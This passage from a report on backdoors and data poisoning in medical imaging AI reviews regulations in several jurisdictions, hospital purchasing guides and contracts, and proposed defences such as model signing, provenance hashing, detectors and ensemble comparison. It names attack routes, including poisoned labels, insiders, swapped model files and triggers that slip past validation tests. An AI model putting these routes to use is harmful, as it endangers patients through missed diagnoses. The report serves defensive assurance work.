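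The Council and Parliament have yet to agree on a final text, so makers can't be sure that Article 15 will apply to their products in August 2028. They would still be wise to start keeping records of who supplied and labelled their data, because those records are hard to reconstruct later.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives, so they originally required software validation but did not explicitly require IT security. They also placed much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. Great Britain accepts many CE-marked devices, and Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so EU rules affect what UK hospitals can buy.

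In 2021, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, began a programme to reform its rules for software and AI. Its 2022 roadmap had eleven work packages. One dealt with cybersecurity, including security requirements, unsupported software and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Another dealt with models that change after authorisation, which could be poisoned during retraining.

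The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems with real products under supervision. The pilot, which ended in 2025, focused on false statements by language models, explanations of a model's answers, and monitoring after sale. Monitoring is the most relevant of these to backdoors, especially if hospitals pool their results. In the earlier example, a hospital with 500 pneumonia cases a month needed nearly two years to notice a trigger on 1% of pneumonia films. Twenty such hospitals pooling their results could notice it in about five weeks if the trigger were equally common at all of them.

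In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new regulatory framework for AI in healthcare, with recommendations planned for 2026. Its call for evidence asked how regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share responsibility. This matters for backdoors because the maker usually holds the training data, while the hospital holds the images on which the software went wrong. An investigator may need both, so it would help if the framework required each side to preserve and share its evidence.

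### International principles and Singapore's guide

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) writes shared guidance that its members can adopt in their own countries. Officials from the FDA and Health Canada led the work on its 2020 security principles, according to the IMDRF project page, *Medical Device Cybersecurity Guide*. Regulators from China, Japan, Brazil and Singapore took part, as did companies such as Philips and Siemens Healthineers. This shared authorship helps explain why national guides make similar recommendations, and it means they may have the same gaps. The 2020 principles deal mainly with conventional device security, and later IMDRF documents cover old devices and software bills of materials (SBOMs).

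The IMDRF published ten principles for machine learning in January 2025, building on a 2021 set from the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA. Under these principles, makers should follow good security practices, use test data independent of the training data, monitor their models and manage the risks of retraining. The 2021 version also included practices to ensure that data are authentic and intact. These would help against poisoning, but the principles do not explain how a maker should demonstrate that its data meet this standard.

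Singapore's Health Sciences Authority published a final cybersecurity guide in August 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the guide recommends security testing, a software bill of materials (SBOM) and a plan for the period after sale. It also describes how responsibility passes gradually from the maker to the healthcare provider as a device nears the end of its supported life.

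That transfer makes sense for a scanner that a hospital can disconnect from its network. It works less well for a backdoored model, because disconnecting the software does not remove the backdoor, and the hospital can't retrain the model without the maker's data. If someone discovers a backdoor after support ends, the hospital may have to stop using the software.

### How the rules compare

| Text | Names poisoning? | Binding? | Evidence required or recommended | Who checks | After authorisation |
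|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | No | Yes | Plan for vulnerabilities, secure processes, SBOM | FDA | Maker fixes vulnerabilities and releases patches |
| FDA draft guidance on AI | Yes | No | Data protection, security tests, performance results | FDA reviewers may ask for it | Encourages a monitoring plan |
| EU MDR, Annex I | No | Yes | Risk management and validation that cover IT security | Notified body for most diagnostic software, partly by sampling | Incident reports, monitoring by the maker and audits |
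| MDCG 2019-16 | No | No | Secure development records and security tests | Notified bodies may use it | Security updates and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, but for medical devices only from August 2, 2028 | Appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning | Notified body, with rights of access to data and, as a last resort, the model | Security throughout the product's life |
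| MDCG guidance on the AI Act | Yes | No | Poisoning covered in risk management and data governance | Notified bodies may use it | Monitoring, logs and incident response |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | No | Yes | Software validation and risk management | The maker alone in the lowest class, otherwise an approved body | Incident reports and monitoring by the maker |
| IMDRF principles | No | No | Good security practice, sound data, independent tests | Nobody, unless a national regulator adopts them | Monitoring and control of retraining |
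| Singapore's 2026 guide | Not in Baker McKenzie's summary | No | Security tests, SBOM and a plan for after sale | Makers and healthcare providers apply it themselves | Responsibility moves gradually to the provider |

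## What hospitals ask before they buy

A hospital can't assume that a regulator has searched a model for backdoors, so its own questions and tests matter. Surveys suggest that hospitals focus on accuracy and bias, and standard purchasing forms contain few questions about tampering with the model itself.

### What the surveys asked

A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of the 2,425 US hospitals analysed, about 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients might deteriorate, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias, MedTech Dive reports. Local checks were more common at hospitals that built their own tools, had higher margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not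 enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

The 61% and 44% probably count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey and reported almost identical shares on that measure, 63% and 44%. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few models raises the shares to 80% and 73%. In the 2024 survey, which 2,253 hospitals answered, 71% had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. About 58% evaluated or monitored most or all of them after installation.

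In 2024, another 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital. A hospital whose head of IT doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model is poorly placed to investigate a suspected backdoor.

The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy, for bias and after installation. It had no questions about the models' security, such as where the training data came from or whether anyone could replace the model file. It covered only models whose results appear in the electronic health record or a linked app, so it may have missed some software that reads scans.

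A newer survey, answered by 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025, does cover scans. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% used AI to help interpret medical images. Of these, 73% got it only from sources other than their electronic records supplier, such as specialist firms or their own staff. A hospital that has vetted its records supplier would therefore usually have to vet its imaging AI separately. The questions printed with the study cover what hospitals use AI for and who developed it, but not how they test or secure it.

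### A purchase in seven phases

The most detailed advice for US buyers is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The Council is the coalition that named model poisoning as a threat to medical devices in 2025. Its voluntary guide divides a product's life into seven phases, numbered 0 to 6.

In phase 0, the hospital decides whether it needs AI and rates the harm a failure could cause as low, medium, high or critical. The Council rates AI-driven triage as high and diagnosis without a physician's review as critical. A higher rating means more checks later. The rating depends on possible harm, not on how often attacks have happened, so it suits a threat with no confirmed cases.

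In phase 1, the hospital investigates the vendor. It asks about training data, outside suppliers and defences against poisoning, and requests a software bill of materials (SBOM) and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) or equivalent documents. In phase 2, it negotiates the contract.

In phase 3, the hospital installs the software in a test system, checks it on local data and draws up a threat model. The Health Sector Coordinating Council mentions backdoors explicitly in this phase. One of the ten risks it takes from a list by OWASP, a software security organisation, is manipulated training data that introduces backdoors. The Council recommends tracking where data came from, vetting data suppliers and comparing outputs with trusted sources. A hospital can compare outputs itself, but usually only the maker can trace the data and vet its suppliers. OWASP wrote the list for language models, and the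 Council tells hospitals to adapt it for imaging systems without explaining how.

Phase 4 covers monitoring and updates. The Council warns that updates often reset a hospital's security settings to the vendor's defaults, so staff should check the settings after every update. They should also retest the model, unless the risk is low enough to rely on the vendor's tests.

In phase 5, the hospital responds to incidents, including poisoning. It preserves evidence, brings in the vendor and can return to an earlier, "known-good" version of the model. Returning to an earlier version would work if an update had introduced the backdoor, but if the backdoor was there from the start, every earlier version would have it too, and the hospital would have to switch the software off.

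Phase 6 is retirement. The Council wants vendors to give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before they end a product, and to destroy the hospital's data afterwards, including logs. Destroying the data protects patients' privacy but could remove evidence of a backdoor that comes to light later. Before the vendor does this, the hospital should export its own copy of the software's results, with dates and version numbers.

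### The questions and the contract

The guide's appendices contain 101 questions: seven on the reasons for buying AI, 25 standard ones for vendors and 69 more about AI. Several of the 69 are relevant to backdoors. Some cover how the vendor trained and tested the model, where the data came from, and whether the vendor can trace data from source to output. Others cover outside models, version control, rollback and how the vendor tests updates.

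One question directly covers controls that prevent data poisoning or adversarial inputs, but its three follow-up prompts are about checking inputs, resisting adversarial attacks and watching for anomalies. A vendor could answer all three by describing how it protects the finished product, without mentioning who can edit its training labels. No question covers whether anyone has searched the finished model for a backdoor. A hospital could fill these gaps by asking who can change a label, whether the system records each change, and which backdoor detection methods the vendor has run on the version for sale.

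Under the sample contract, the vendor must send detailed release notes at least 30 days before an update, let the hospital try the update in a test system, and help it return to the old version if performance gets worse. The hospital can delay or reject an update that does not meet its validation criteria, but a backdoored update could meet all of them.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council also advises hospitals to require that they approve any update that changes the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections to other systems. This list does not clearly cover retraining the same architecture on new data. Another clause requires approval for training changes that affect how the model handles patient data, but poisoned training data might not affect that. Hospitals should therefore add retraining to the list and ask where the new data came from.

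Other sample clauses let the hospital audit the vendor's security and data handling with 30 days' notice. They would require the vendor to describe the training data, share the results of security tests, and revalidate the model after every update and at least once a year. The vendor would also have to report critical incidents within two hours and others within 24, and provide logs and forensic help.

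Two clauses in the contract could make a backdoor harder to find. One forbids the hospital to reverse engineer the software or try to extract the model. A vendor could argue that this rules out trigger reconstruction, even by an expert the hospital had hired. The other makes security assessments and performance results confidential, which could stop a hospital from comparing odd errors with other hospitals. The contract does preserve each side's duty to report safety events to regulators. A hospital could ask for exceptions for security testing and for warning other users.

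Even a vendor that accepts every clause will give some answers that the hospital cannot verify:

| What the hospital asks | What it can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | Whether the answer fits the regulator's public summary and any published study | That the answer is complete and nobody altered the data |
| Who could change the labels? | Written procedures, and sample logs if the contract allows an audit | That staff follow the procedures and the logs are complete |
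| Which outside models does the product contain? | Whether anyone has published a warning about them | That the list is complete and the suppliers trained them safely |
| Is this the model that the maker released? | The file's hash or signature, if the model runs on a local server | The maker's word, if the model runs in the cloud |
| Will the maker announce every change? | Whether results on a fixed set of scans have changed | That no change has left those results alone |
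| Has the maker validated the update? | The hospital's own results on past scans | How the model treats scans with a trigger |
| Can the hospital go back to the old version? | A rehearsal in the test system | That the old version has no backdoor |

Rerunning the fixed set of scans is cheap and also works for cloud products. If the software shows raw scores and always gives the same scan the same score, retraining will almost certainly change some scores slightly, even where the diagnosis stays the same. If the scores change, the hospital can ask why nobody told it about an update. But this check would miss a signature backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues designed.

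*Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (Health Sector Coordinating Council, 2026) announces a framework that helps hospitals organise their oversight of AI security risks, including data poisoning. Hospitals should use the framework with the purchasing guide. The Council has also revised its model contract language for medical technology, first released in 2022. 24x7 Magazine reports that the new version separates the duties of hospitals and manufacturers more clearly and reflects recent changes in regulation. It applies to medical technology in general, so a hospital buying AI may still need the purchasing guide's clauses on changes to the AI model.

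### Standard forms in the United States and England

US hospitals commonly ask device makers for a Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security (MDS2), a standard form with mostly yes-or-no questions on topics such as user logins, audit logs, encryption, remote access and software patches. The answers help a hospital judge how easily an intruder could replace a model file or alter a scan. The 2019 edition has no questions about training data or model weights, so even a perfectly completed form may not reveal a poisoned model.

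In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight, test AI locally, monitor it and train their staff. Its advice on data security mainly concerns protecting patients' information. The most useful part for finding backdoors may be its call for confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent organisations. If 50 hospitals each saw one strange error from the same product, an organisation that received all the reports could spot a pattern that no single hospital could see.

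In England, NHS buyers use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and usability. The security evidence includes penetration tests, which would not find a backdoor in a model's weights.

The clinical-safety part draws on two NHS standards. DCB0129 applies to the maker of a health IT product and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs it. The maker and the installer must each appoint a qualified clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. For stroke software, the maker's log might include "scan with a blocked artery reported as normal". The hospital's log would record how its staff would catch that error.

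This approach can protect patients from a backdoor that nobody has thought of, because a second reading can catch a wrong answer whatever its cause. However, the standards rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and past errors are a poor guide to the likelihood of sabotage, as the FDA points out for security failures in general. If a hospital rates a missed stroke as "very unlikely" because the software rarely misses one, it has overlooked the possibility that an attacker could make the software miss strokes.

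### A 300-bed hospital buys stroke software

Suppose a 300-bed hospital wants to buy an FDA-cleared tool that looks for blocked brain arteries on CT scans and alerts the stroke team. The Council's scheme classes the tool as AI-driven triage and rates it high risk, so the hospital should send the full questionnaire, evaluate the tool formally and test what staff will do if it fails.

For its acceptance test, the hospital collects 1,000 past scans from patients with suspected strokes, 100 of whom had a blocked artery. Specialists confirm the diagnoses from later scans and treatment records, because the original reports may contain the same mistakes as the software. The tool flags 90 of the 100 blocked arteries and correctly clears 855 of the other 900 scans. Its sensitivity is 90% (95% confidence interval about 83% to 94%), and its specificity is 95% (about 93% to 96%).

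This is good evidence that the tool works on the hospital's ordinary patients. If its true sensitivity in those patients were only 75%, it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of flagging 90 or more of the 100. The test could also uncover practical problems, such as scans that the tool rejects because the slices are too thick.

A hospital could learn more by breaking down the results by scanner. Suppose 40 of the 100 blocked arteries were scanned on an older machine and 60 on a newer one, and the tool flagged 32 of the 40 and 58 of the 60. If the machine made no difference, the chance of at least eight of the ten misses coming from the older one would be less than 1%. The hospital should then ask the maker whether the training data included scans from that model. The cause might be a shortcut the tool learned by accident or poor image quality, and either would be a reason not to use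 the tool on that machine yet.

Like any test on ordinary scans, this one would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. It could also miss a common trigger if the hospital removes it while preparing the scans. Staff often delete names, dates and other text before they send scans to a vendor for testing. If the trigger were a piece of text in a corner of the image, they would delete it too, but it would still appear in the scans the software reads in everyday use. Where privacy rules allow, the hospital should run the test inside its own network, on unaltered scans that reach the software by the normal route.

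The results apply only to the version tested, so the hospital should keep the 1,000 scans and run each update on them. Suppose a new version flags 83 of the 100 blocked arteries instead of 90. Comparing the two versions scan by scan can show that the drop is unlikely to be chance, even though their confidence intervals overlap. If the new version misses eight arteries that the old one flagged and finds only one that the old one missed, chance would produce such an uneven split about 4% of the time. That is enough to hold the update and ask the maker for an explanation. The maker should not receive the scans, because it could then train the model to do well on them.

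A simple rule about how staff use the tool would protect patients better than a larger test. The hospital could put every suspected stroke at the top of the radiologist's list, whatever the software reports, and use its alerts only to call the stroke team sooner. If a backdoor then made the software miss a stroke, the team would be called later than with an alert, but the scan would not wait behind routine cases.

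### Small hospitals and old equipment

A smaller hospital would struggle to run this test. If it saw five blocked arteries a year, it would need 20 years to collect 100. Several small hospitals could pool their scans, or use results from a larger hospital with similar scanners and patients.

In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had tested most or all of their models locally for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in health systems, according to Chang and colleagues. The share was 59% among critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, and 75% among hospitals with 100 to 399 beds, like the one in the example.

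Even large organisations may lack a place to test AI software. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 93% of health systems use AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council acknowledges that a duplicate test system requires money and staff time, and lets each hospital decide whether the risk justifies one. It advises small and rural hospitals to start with a basic set of questions. For diagnostic software, those questions should at least cover which outside models the product contains, who can change its training data and how the hospital will learn about updates. A small hospital may also have little power to negotiate, so it would make sense to buy jointly with others or adopt a contract that a larger health system has already negotiated.

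Old equipment makes it easier to tamper with a scan or a model file. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that hospitals often run critical services on legacy systems. They also relax some security controls because a delay could harm a patient. For example, computers on wards may stay logged in for a whole shift, and in an emergency staff can open records first and justify the access afterwards. An attacker could use a logged-in computer to change stored scans if the account has permission to do so.

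If a hospital can't patch an old scanner or server, it can put the device on a separate part of the network, limit its connections to the systems it needs, and keep its logs elsewhere. These steps make it harder to add a trigger or replace a model file, but they do not remove a backdoor already in the model.

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 addressed access to cyber tools for operators such as rural hospitals. The order does not mention data poisoning, but better tools could help these hospitals keep intruders out of their image archives and the servers that run diagnostic models. The tools would not stop a backdoor that arrived in a properly signed update.

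## Assurance processes that have been proposed

Hospitals can do little about a backdoor that arrives inside a genuine product, so most proposals for stronger assurance involve the maker, the regulator or an outside examiner. These proposals differ in which of an attacker's five possible entry points they protect: training data, pretrained models, insiders, updates and replaced files. Abtahi and colleagues arrange their proposals in four layers (monitoring, active defence, governance and design) and accept that no single layer is enough.

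### Provenance records and AIBOMs

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the software bill of materials (SBOM) to models. For stroke software, it might list the pretrained model and its supplier, the hospitals that provided scans, the firm that labelled the scans and the version of the finished weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that standards bodies, government agencies and companies are increasingly discussing AIBOMs. Two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for models and datasets.

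In its account of CISA's guidance on SBOMs for AI, CyberMaterial similarly suggests that buyers ask large vendors which outside foundation models they depend on. Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share threat information, warned in July 2026 that traditional vendor reviews are no longer enough for AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight*.

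Guidance for device makers is further behind. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) outlined a "secure by design" guide for AI-enabled devices, which would cover data poisoning and model manipulation and support the use of AIBOMs. The Council also planned a classification of AI security risks and short briefs for developers, product managers and security teams. These plans did not yet give makers recommendations to follow. The Council had expected to publish its AI guidance by the end of March 2026, but its *Q2 2026 Report* (2026) still listed the device guide for the second half of the year. A search of news since mid-August found no published version.

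Records are more useful if nobody can change them later without being detected. A maker can hash each training image together with its label, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left. If the maker gives that final hash to the regulator, any later change to the dataset will produce a hash that doesn't match. To prove that a particular image was among a million, the maker needs only the image, its label and about 20 hashes, so an investigator need not see other patients' images.

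Keeping such records takes little work if the maker starts early. They help investigators trace a backdoor that entered through training data, a pretrained model, an insider or an update, but don't detect one. Makers who object that their suppliers and data sources are trade secrets could give the full list to the regulator in confidence and a shorter one to hospitals. A dishonest supplier could still submit false information at the start, and the hashes would not expose it.

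Federated learning is harder to document because the maker never sees the images. To counter an attack on a pathology model trained this way, Abtahi and colleagues recommend Byzantine-robust aggregation, which limits the influence of any one hospital. For example, if nine hospitals propose changing a weight by about 1 and another hospital proposes 50, the average is about 5.9, but the median is still about 1. However, an attacker can keep each change within the normal range, and Abtahi and colleagues call these methods inadequate against sophisticated attacks.

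### Signing the model file

A digital signature protects a model between the maker and the hospital. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. For a model on a hospital's own server, the check could work like this:

1. The maker calculates a hash of every file that affects the result, including the weights, the settings and the code that prepares each scan.
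2. The maker lists these hashes with the product's name and version number, and signs the list with a private key. The key stays in a device that can sign files but won't reveal the key.
3. The hospital's server receives the files, the signed list and, by a separate route, the matching public key.
4. Each time the software starts, the server uses the public key to check the signature on the list.
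5. The server recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the hospital has approved this version.
6. If everything matches, the server loads the model. Otherwise it alerts the IT staff, and radiologists read the scans without the software.

If an intruder replaces the weights, step 5 fails because the new file has a different hash. If the intruder also edits the list to match, step 4 fails because the signature is no longer valid. The version check stops someone from reinstalling an old, genuine release with a known backdoor.

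The intruder could instead alter the program that does the checking or swap the public key, so the server should keep both where ordinary administrators can't change them. The check also misses tampering with a model that is already running in memory, which Eclypsium warned about. With a cloud product, the hospital has to rely on the company that runs the server.

The start-up check would also accept a model that the maker had unknowingly trained on poisoned films. The signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the model learned before then. An insider with permission to sign releases could sign a tampered model, although requiring signatures from two people would make this harder.

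Hospitals may mistake a valid signature for a safety certificate, which is a reason to explain signatures properly. Signatures are still worth using because they are inexpensive and make it much harder to replace a model file.

### Mandatory testing before authorisation

Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring adversarial testing, including tests of resistance to poisoning, in every application and in later validation. They also call for guidance on monitoring for signs of poisoning and reporting suspected attacks. They say that EU law lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing. This criticism is fair in that Article 15 of the AI Act, although it names poisoning, doesn't prescribe a test.

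A regulator could ask for two kinds of evidence. First, the maker would run detectors such as trigger reconstruction on the finished model and report the results. Second, the maker would test its own controls by having staff who are not involved in data checking add 250 poisoned films to a copy of the training data, to see whether the usual checks caught them. The maker already has most of the necessary access. Some of the software is free, including Tamang's open-source tool aegis-scan, which runs both spectral signatures and activation clustering. Most of the cost would be staff time, computing and repeated training.

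Choosing a pass mark is difficult. Tamang's detectors worked well on chest X-rays but missed a highly effective backdoor in everyday photographs. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a detector finds 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and a regulator uses it on 335 products, the number of US authorisations in 2025. If one product has a backdoor, the regulator has an 80% chance of catching it and can expect about 17 false alarms. On average, only about one in 22 flagged products would have a backdoor.

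These rates are invented, but they show why an alarm should lead to closer examination rather than automatic refusal. A pass would be useful evidence but not proof, since it would lower the chance that a given product has a backdoor from 0.30% to about 0.06%.

The regulator could also have an examiner test the detector on the particular product by planting backdoors in ten copies of the model and counting how many it finds. Even if the detector found all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to backdoors like those planted. Training ten copies of a large model would also be expensive.

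A pass mark makes more sense for testing the maker's own controls. A company that can't find 250 obviously marked and mislabelled films in its own dataset has weak data checks, and a regulator could reasonably refuse authorisation. Such a test would offer some protection against poisoned data and crude backdoors in pretrained models. An insider who knows the test could design an attack to evade it, and the maker would have to repeat it after each retraining. It also would not protect against someone replacing a file in the hospital.

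### Examination by an independent laboratory

An outside laboratory with the weights and training data could run all the detectors without relying on the maker's staff. It could also repeat the training with the recorded data, code and random numbers. If an insider had edited the weights afterwards, the laboratory's model would differ from the maker's. Rounding differences between chips may prevent an exact match, so the laboratory would need similar hardware or would have to allow small differences. Allowing them could let an attacker hide a small change.

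Repeating the training would also reproduce any backdoor from poisoned data, so the laboratory would have to inspect the data as well. The maker could guard against a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, like Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier version, by finalizing its data and code first and then using numbers from a public source at a time agreed in advance. The US standards institute NIST, for example, publishes new random numbers every minute.

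TrojAI's blind tests provide some evidence for independent examination, though they did not involve medical devices. There is no good estimate of what a full examination of a device would cost. The laboratory would hold valuable models and patients' images from many companies, which would make it a target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by working on the maker's computers, but it should then check that the model it examined has the same hash as the signed release, in case someone at the maker supplied a clean copy.

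Existing plans for health-AI laboratories have focused mainly on testing models for accuracy and bias on data from varied groups of patients. In 2023, Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories in the medical journal *JAMA*, and in 2024 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) drafted a framework for certifying such laboratories. In August 2026, CHAI set up a work group on cybersecurity risks from the most advanced AI models (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*). The group plans to write playbooks to help organisations defend themselves against these models and use them. This work is useful, but it is not a programme for examining diagnostic devices, and there is little public evidence that any laboratory routinely searches the devices' weights and training data for backdoors.

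Critics of the laboratory plans worried that large technology companies and health systems would judge their smaller competitors. A laboratory that depends on makers for its income may also hesitate to give them unfavourable results. Regulators could reduce both problems by assigning laboratories to products and collecting the fees themselves. The EU's notified bodies could use their access rights under the AI Act to do some of the laboratories' work, but makers choose and pay them.

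### Routine cleansing

A maker could treat every new model as if it might contain a backdoor, and train it further on trusted data or prune it without first trying to prove that anything was wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs about removing backdoors without detecting them give this idea some theoretical support, but they don't cover diagnostic networks.

The practical evidence is mixed. Khan and colleagues' repair nearly eliminated one backdoor but left others working on more than half of the triggered images. In the earlier example of five women targeted in a screening programme, reducing the attack success rate to 5% would lower the expected number of missed cancers from 2.9 to about 0.15, while reducing it to 50% would lower the number only to about 1.5.

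The case for cleansing is strongest when a pretrained model comes from an outside supplier, because the maker can't inspect the model's training data but may have trustworthy films of its own. Cleansing could also weaken a backdoor that entered through the maker's data, as long as the trusted films come from somewhere else. It offers little protection against an insider who runs the cleansing or edits the model afterwards, and none against someone who replaces the model file later.

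Makers might reasonably object that cleansing changes a working model to fix a problem it probably doesn't have. They could avoid much of the extra expense by cleansing the model before clinical validation, so they validate it only once. If accuracy fell noticeably, they could return to the original and look for another way to check it. Advertising the cleansed model as free of backdoors would still be misleading.

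### Comparing independently built models

Abtahi and colleagues propose using MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) to look for poisoning. Several different models analyze the same case, and software compares their answers. The clinician sees the majority answer and any that differ, with a record of which model gave each. For a pneumonia detector, they suggest comparing the current version's answers with those of the previous two versions and of other vendors' products.

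A hospital could compare a diagnostic model with older versions or with other vendors' models, since this requires only their outputs. Comparison with an older version could expose a backdoor introduced by an update. Comparison with other vendors' models could also expose one that came from training data, a pretrained model or an insider, provided that those models don't share the compromised source. AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) would help the hospital check whether two products rely on the same pretrained model.

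Abtahi and colleagues suggest first measuring how often the models normally disagree, then looking for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreement about one group of patients. They would suspect one vendor's model if it differed from all the others. If the models agreed with each other but not with their older versions, they would take this as a sign of a legitimate change in medicine. That second conclusion is risky if the vendors all retrained on data from the same poisoned archive.

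A rough calculation shows how much work this could involve. Suppose a hospital runs two models on 5,000 films a month, 500 of which show pneumonia, and each model misreads 10% of the films. If their errors are independent, the models will disagree on 18% of the films, or 900 a month. Now suppose a backdoor in the hospital's main product hides pneumonia on five films. The extra disagreements would be too few to notice in the monthly total, which would typically vary by about 27.

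A radiologist who reviewed every disagreement would probably see four or five of those films, because the second model would normally flag them. At two minutes a film, the reviews would take 30 hours a month. The hospital could halve the work by reviewing only films that its main product classifies as normal and the second model flags as diseased. These would still include the cases in which a backdoor might hide pneumonia. Real models tend to make errors on the same films, so there would probably be fewer disagreements.

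Abtahi and colleagues label their MEDLEY configurations unvalidated. Nobody has measured the computing costs, the number of alerts or the burden on clinicians. Some triggers might also fool more than one model, since several that Eggen and colleagues tested also worked on a network with no backdoor. A hospital could begin with a silent trial, in which the second model doesn't affect patient care. Researchers could plant a backdoor in a test copy of one model and count how many triggered films the comparison detects.

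### Checks on incoming scans, and rollback

Other checks would block the trigger, however the backdoor got in. A scanner could sign each image, and the server could check the signature before the model reads it. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. This would expose a trigger someone added in the image archive, but not one the patient wore as an object during the scan. Many older scanners would need new software to sign images or could not sign them at all.

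In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed STRIP, a check that blends the incoming image with several other images. A model's answer usually varies between blends, so an answer that stays the same may mean that a trigger is overriding the rest of the image. A hospital checking 5,000 films a month with 20 blends each would need 100,000 extra readings, which a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second could finish in under two minutes. STRIP requires only the model's outputs. Its original tests used handwritten digits, everyday photographs and traffic signs, and the results may not carry over to scans because diagnostic models often depend on small details that blending could destroy.

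Filtering is less promising because Khan and colleagues' attack still worked more than half the time after it, and a filter strong enough to remove a faint trigger might also remove a small tumour. A hospital could limit that danger by using the filtered image only for comparison and the original for diagnosis.

If these checks or the hospital's monitoring find a possible problem, staff need a quick way to return to an earlier version. The Health Sector Coordinating Council included secure, verifiable model backups in its plans for guidance on cyber operations. A useful backup contains the earlier version's settings and image-preparation code as well as its weights, because the same weights can produce different results if the software prepares scans differently.

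Storing an old model costs little, but keeping it compatible with new scanners and software takes work. An old version may also have known security flaws, and the start-up check described above would reject it unless the hospital approved it again. Rolling back to an old version helps with bad updates and replaced files once someone has noticed them, but staff also need a rehearsed plan for working without the software.

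### A safety case that includes attackers

NHS standards already require a safety case for health IT, and this could cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method of building safety cases for machine learning, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the scope of the assessment, safety requirements, data, training, model verification and deployment.

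Using AMLAS, the maker of an autonomous pneumonia detector might begin with the hazard "film with pneumonia reported as normal and not seen by a radiologist". The requirements would include ordinary sensitivity and resistance to plausible triggers. The data stage would cover who could change labels, and the training stage would cover the pretrained model and the random numbers. Verification would include trigger reconstruction as well as clinical tests, and deployment would include the signature check and the plan for switching the software off. AMLAS focuses on safety, so the maker would have to add much of the material about attackers.

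This way of working can reveal a poorly supported claim that might go unnoticed in separate security and clinical reports. Suppose the only evidence for the claim "the pretrained model contains no backdoor" is a letter from the model's supplier. The software's maker might then search the model for triggers, or decide that a radiologist must read every film. A security team working alone might not consider the second option, because it changes the clinical workflow.

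In 2022, Festor and colleagues assessed the safety of software that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four hazards and changed the software's training to discourage dangerous recommendations, which improved its safety without reducing its performance. Their study shows that a structured safety assessment can improve a medical model, but it did not test resistance to backdoors.

A safety case takes a lot of expert time, and it can turn into a paperwork exercise. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had been done poorly and had missed serious dangers. One remedy is to pay an independent team to look for flaws in the argument. For example, the team could try to insert marked films into a copy of the training data without anyone noticing. A safety case can cover all five points of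 entry, but it protects them only if the evidence behind it is good.

### Simpler models that doctors can check

Abtahi and colleagues suggest designs whose intermediate steps people can verify, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate. Their example is Dynasmile, an orthodontic system that uses a video of a patient's smile to locate 13 landmarks on the face and teeth, then calculates eight measurements from them. A simple rule could reject a landmark that a poisoned model had put in an anatomically impossible place. They also describe neural networks with medical rules built in, one of which predicted diabetes with up to 80.52% accuracy, similar to that of less transparent models.

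On a chest X-ray, software could check for an enlarged heart by drawing one line across the heart and another across the chest. If the lines measure 15 cm and 28 cm, the ratio is 0.54, above the usual limit of about 0.5. A backdoor that shortened the first line to 13 cm would lower the ratio to 0.46, but a radiologist could see that the line stopped short of the heart's edge.

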